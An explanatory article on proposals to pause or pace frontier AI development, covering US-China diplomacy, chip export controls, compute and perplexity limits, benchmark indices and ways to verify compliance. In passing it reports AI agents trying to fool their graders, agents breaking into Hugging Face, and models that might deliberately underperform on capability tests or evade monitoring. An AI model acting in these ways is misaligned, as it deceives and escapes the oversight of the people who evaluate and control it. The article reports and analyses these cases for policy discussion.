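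Amodei considered a global slowdown more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would regulate the pace of their own companies. To make this possible, they would hold China back through export controls on chips, tighter security at the labs and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. China would also slow itself down a little because AI threatens the Communist Party, and the two sides would negotiate a few limits, such as a ban on "the most horrific military uses of AI".

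China's restraint is the most speculative part. A government that fears what its citizens might learn from chatbots can censor the chatbots and still train stronger models for its laboratories and its army.

Lifland instead wants the United States to pause AI research and development first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He doubts that domestic measures can gain enough time. In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These forecasts are very uncertain, but even if the delay were five times as long, one country's waiting period would gain less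 than a year.

Pausing first would show China that the United States is willing to stop, but it would use up part of the American lead before China had promised anything. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit that loss.

### What China has agreed to

China's government has supported international cooperation on AI safety in general terms. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. In November 2024 it agreed with the United States that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 it proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI. None of this commits China to limiting training or admitting inspectors. The Reuters story on Amodei's post includes no response from Beijing.

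Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, writing about the June essay, concluded that a pause would be viable only if both the United States and China took part. Their conclusion matches Amodei's condition, but it is a university analysis, not government policy.

In September 2026, President Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei applauded the White House for steps it took during the visit to establish an incident reporting hotline with China. Such a hotline could be very useful. After the July break-in, Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might reasonably suspect the American government, and American officials could call quickly to explain that a test had gone wrong.

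A hotline doesn't limit what anyone builds, though. The United States and the Soviet Union set up theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and took another nine years to sign their first agreement limiting long-range missiles.

### Do chip export controls help or hinder?

The United States restricts sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei is one of the best-known supporters of this policy. In January, when President Trump was easing the restrictions to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there, Amodei called such sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He wants the United States to try to coordinate with China while keeping the controls.

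There is a good case that the controls help. With fewer chips, Chinese companies progress more slowly, so American companies can slow down too without falling behind. China would also have a reason to negotiate, because the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. Fewer chips are also easier to track.

The controls also make an agreement less attractive to China. A pause that begins while China is behind would keep it behind, and Chinese leaders may suspect that this is its purpose. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accused Amodei of stirring up the AI cold war he claims not to want, and noted that Amodei had called his own position on China "hawkish". The controls may also make a pause harder to verify in the long run, because they encourage China to make its own chips, and American sales records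 would not show where those are.

The missile negotiations of the 1980s suggest that pressure and diplomacy can work together, though pressure can also interrupt talks. In 1979 NATO decided to station new missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate about them. When the first missiles arrived in 1983, the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987. The talks had stopped for about sixteen months, long enough for a company that produces three generations of AI models a year to produce four.

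The controls probably make it safer for the United States to slow down, but they make a treaty less likely unless the United States is willing to trade some of them away. If it kept them whatever China offered, they would have no value in a negotiation.

### Why a limit on computing power wears out

Even if every important developer wanted to stop, they would still need to agree on what to stop. The simplest measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity used, and the length of the run in seconds.

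Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and uses 40 percent of their capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations then takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. With 100,000 chips, the same run would take about 29 days.

A government can calculate this before the run begins, without seeing the model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper involving Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a fixed limit soon allows much better models:

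| Time after the limit begins | What 10<sup>26</sup> operations can do, in terms of the original methods | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 1 year | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 2 years | 3.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

After two years, the limit permits what once needed 36 times as much compute. Even if efficiency only tripled each year, the figure would be nine times. Lawmakers could lower the limit every year, but they would have to guess how fast the methods were improving, because companies keep the best ones secret.

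Anthropic's recent models show that the number has become misleading. The company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of them advanced the frontier. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> at the start of the year would not have affected most of Anthropic's releases, though it might have sounded strict.

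### What perplexity measures

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A language model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every word fragment that might come next. If it gave the fragments that really came next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>n</sub>, then:

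loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

If a model gives the four fragments of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.83, and the loss is about 1.04. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.83 equally likely fragments. A model that always predicted the right fragment with certainty would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

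Pachocki regards training a model as training a compressor. A good predictor can store a text in less space because it only has to record how the text differs from its predictions. In the example, the model needs six bits for the four fragments, or 1.5 bits each. He believes most of a model's intelligence comes from this process and that other training methods mainly make use of it.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next fragment of code rose from 37 to 47 percent.

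Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects improvements in training methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes this argument from Tenobrus, whom he identifies as being from METR. Tenobrus was not sure perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

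### OpenAI's limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Pachocki later told MIT Technology Review, "We must establish a stopping point".

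Like Amodei's pacing rule, such limits would become a pause if safety work fell behind. But as The Rupture Brief notes, Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier. Each company would therefore measure its own models and, presumably, decide whether it had met the milestone. This arrangement might help companies that already trust one another, but the United States and China would need an outside party to decide.

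Pachocki acknowledged several problems. Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, and a company can't tell how much room for improvement remains. It also can't tell from a given loss which dangerous abilities a model will have, which makes it hard to say in advance where the first limit should be.

### Kaplan's reply

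Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but gave three reasons why loss is a poor limit by itself.

The first is that loss only measures pretraining and therefore misses what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) and the Japanese site oaoage give some of Kaplan's examples, which compare OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

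| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic has an interest in how people measure its rival's models, but the scores look fair. Epoch AI rates o1 at about 143 and o3 at about 147 on its own index.

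Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. A company could change how it trains a model so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test text, which would make its perplexity infinite, the worst possible score. An inspector would notice such a crude trick, but might miss a subtler one. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, for example if a company changes how its model divides words into fragments.

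The third and most serious objection is that if companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed training environment can reward cheating. Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that leads to more reinforcement learning could make models more likely to try to fool their graders, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

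Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those models could then get around the perplexity limit by building better models in other ways. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. They think most of the objections show that companies need other limits as well.

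Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that among downloadable reasoning models built on equally good pretraining, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as at the open frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Epoch found that the frontier had advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the limit could reduce this to about 7, slightly more than the 6 points a year Epoch reports for models without reasoning.

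Ivanov is unsure, with good reason, whether the result applies to the leading companies. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would move people and chips to reinforcement learning, and progress might then be faster than he estimates. A perplexity limit could therefore slow AI development but would not be enough to pause it.

### Benchmarks and the danger of saving up progress

Benchmark scores capture the effects of every stage of training. Any single benchmark soon becomes too easy, but the index described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* combines nearly 40, which allows comparisons over a long period, even between models tested on different benchmarks.

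But a company can only test a model that is finished or nearly finished, and by then the company has already done much of the work a pause should prevent. It could also train the model to do badly on the tests, or the model might deliberately do badly without being trained to. The index may also miss a dangerous ability, because a model can get much better at hacking while its average score hardly changes.

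Besides loss, Kaplan suggests tracking a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to watch how much AI contributes to building new models and whether people are getting better at monitoring them.

These measures are closer to the real danger but much harder to use in a treaty. Even from inside Anthropic, METR got very different estimates of the company's speed-up when it used different methods. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept the lowest estimate if an American company preferred it. Compute is a cruder measure, but two governments that distrust each other could agree on how to count it.

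| Measure | What it misses | What a rival would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More efficient training methods | Chips and a record of how the company used them |
| Perplexity | Most of what happens after pretraining | The pretrained model, tested on text it has never seen |
| Benchmark scores | Abilities that the tests don't cover | The finished model |
| Speed-up of AI research | Sudden changes in what a model can do | Internal data, staff and unreleased models |

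Any of these limits would also let companies save up better training methods for later. If efficiency improved sixfold during a one-year pause, a company could resume training on the same chips as if it had six times as much compute. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem. They would also limit research on training methods, but that would be hard to check because researchers can test many ideas on a few chips.

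A pause could still be useful. Safety researchers would have had the year to work, and governments could raise the limit gradually instead of removing it all at once. But the end of a pause needs as much planning as the beginning, because a sudden collapse could lead to the fastest progress yet.

### Detecting a violation and verifying compliance

Anthropic calls detection a lower standard than verification. Detection only requires noticing a forbidden training run. Verification requires satisfying a rival that everyone is keeping the agreement, including in places the rival has not thought to look. A spy might detect a secret data centre, but a government that finds none still does not know whether one exists.

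Anthropic thinks even detection is much harder for AI than for other technologies. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, which satellites can photograph and which have only one purpose. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but one that trains a forbidden model looks the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. The same chips can do both jobs, and a company could switch between them overnight.

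More efficient training methods would make a secret run easier to hide each year. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips needed 289 days for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. After two years of sixfold yearly gains in efficiency, they could train an equally good model in 8 days, or 280 chips could do it in the original time. If intelligence agencies had a 10 percent chance each month of noticing a 10,000-chip run, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching the 289-day run before it finished, but less than a 3 percent chance for the 8-day run.

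These figures are for models only as good as those at the start of the pause. A cheater who wanted to go well beyond the frontier would need a larger training run, so the biggest violations would be easier to catch. An agreement can also work without every violator being caught, because even a modest chance of discovery might deter a company that stood to lose its chips, its customers and perhaps its executives' freedom. Deterrence is weaker against a government, or against a company that expects its secret model to put it beyond punishment.

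Developers may know little about their rivals even when all of them are honest. 机器之心 reported that Kaplan's figures included three internal models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above the company's best public model. Anthropic broke no rule by keeping these models private, but a rival who judged the company by its products would have underestimated its capabilities.

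### What the missile treaty shows

Favaro and Clark cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can build a system for checking a complex technology. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1987, agreeing to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each side let the other's inspectors visit its bases at short notice.

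American inspectors also spent years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Votkinsk still made a permitted missile with a part that closely resembled part of a banned one, so the Americans could scan containers leaving the factory. This is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because two hostile governments allowed foreign inspectors at the gates of secret factories and found a way to tell a permitted missile from a banned one without seeing its full design.

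The comparison has limits. Inspectors could count missiles and watch workers destroy them, whereas a company can copy a model in minutes and nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to train one. The treaty also banned a whole category of weapon, so a single missile in that range proved a violation. A pause would forbid only some uses of chips, so the fact that chips were running wouldn't prove a violation. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither could gain a decisive advantage by hiding a few missiles, but somebody who kept training AI in secret might inherit the lead, as Anthropic warned.

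The talks that led to this treaty took only six years, including the Soviet walkout, but the negotiators could rely on satellites and on lessons from their countries' earlier agreements. No such groundwork exists for AI. The treaty also eventually failed. Inspections ended in 2001, and the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. An AI pause would be worthless if accusations went unresolved for five years.

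### Chips, data centres and inspectors

Governments could check a pause at several points, starting with the chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Manufacturers could register each chip's serial number and report who bought it, and inspectors could visit data centres to confirm that the chips were still there. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a signal from a trusted computer. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from that computer.

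To find out what a chip is being used for, as well as where it is, inspectors could attach devices to the network inside a data centre. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, while a much smaller group can answer a customer's question. If inspectors restricted the connections between groups of chips, the company could keep serving customers, but large training runs would be much slower. This works less well against reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which makes its traffic look more like ordinary use.

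Inspectors could also check a training run that a company declares. The company would record the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the data it used. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on their own chips and see whether they got nearly the same result. If the company had lied about one interval in ten and the inspectors checked 20, they would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one lie. But this would only show that the company had been honest about the declared run. To rule out a second, undeclared run, the inspectors would need to account for the rest of the company's chips.

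Finally, people can notice what devices miss. Embedded evaluators can read internal messages and ask why a group of chips is missing from the records, and employees can report a secret project if the law protects them. This may be the quickest method to introduce, since METR already works inside Anthropic. But it depends on people being free to speak, so it is less reliable in China, or in any country whose government is organizing the cheating.

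All of these methods could expose secrets. A record of a training run contains much of what a competitor would like to steal, and the American and Chinese governments would both worry that inspectors were spies. Anthropic invited METR in and still heavily redacted its findings. Inspectors would need equipment that reports only whether a company is keeping to the limit, and each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with it. Engineers know how to build some of the parts, but no two governments use such a system to check each other's AI training.

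Live in the Future's *Anthropic Proposed a Global AI Pause 101 Days After Removing Its Own* compares verifying an AI pause with nuclear inspections, where the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors about 1,300 facilities for $418 million a year. That is probably close to the agency's entire regular budget, so inspections alone should cost less. A single frontier AI company earns far more than that, so money is not the main obstacle. AI inspectors have nothing to look for that is as distinctive as nuclear materials, which give off radiation and are hard to make.

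So far there are only evaluators inside Anthropic, promises of similar access elsewhere, American restrictions on chip sales, and the beginnings of a hotline. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their loss figures, but each company tests its models on its own private code, so nobody can compare the figures directly. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the frontier companies. The third party would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it, and the companies would have to let it run their unreleased models. Pachocki and Kaplan both say they want shared measures, and their companies could try this one without a treaty or slowing down.
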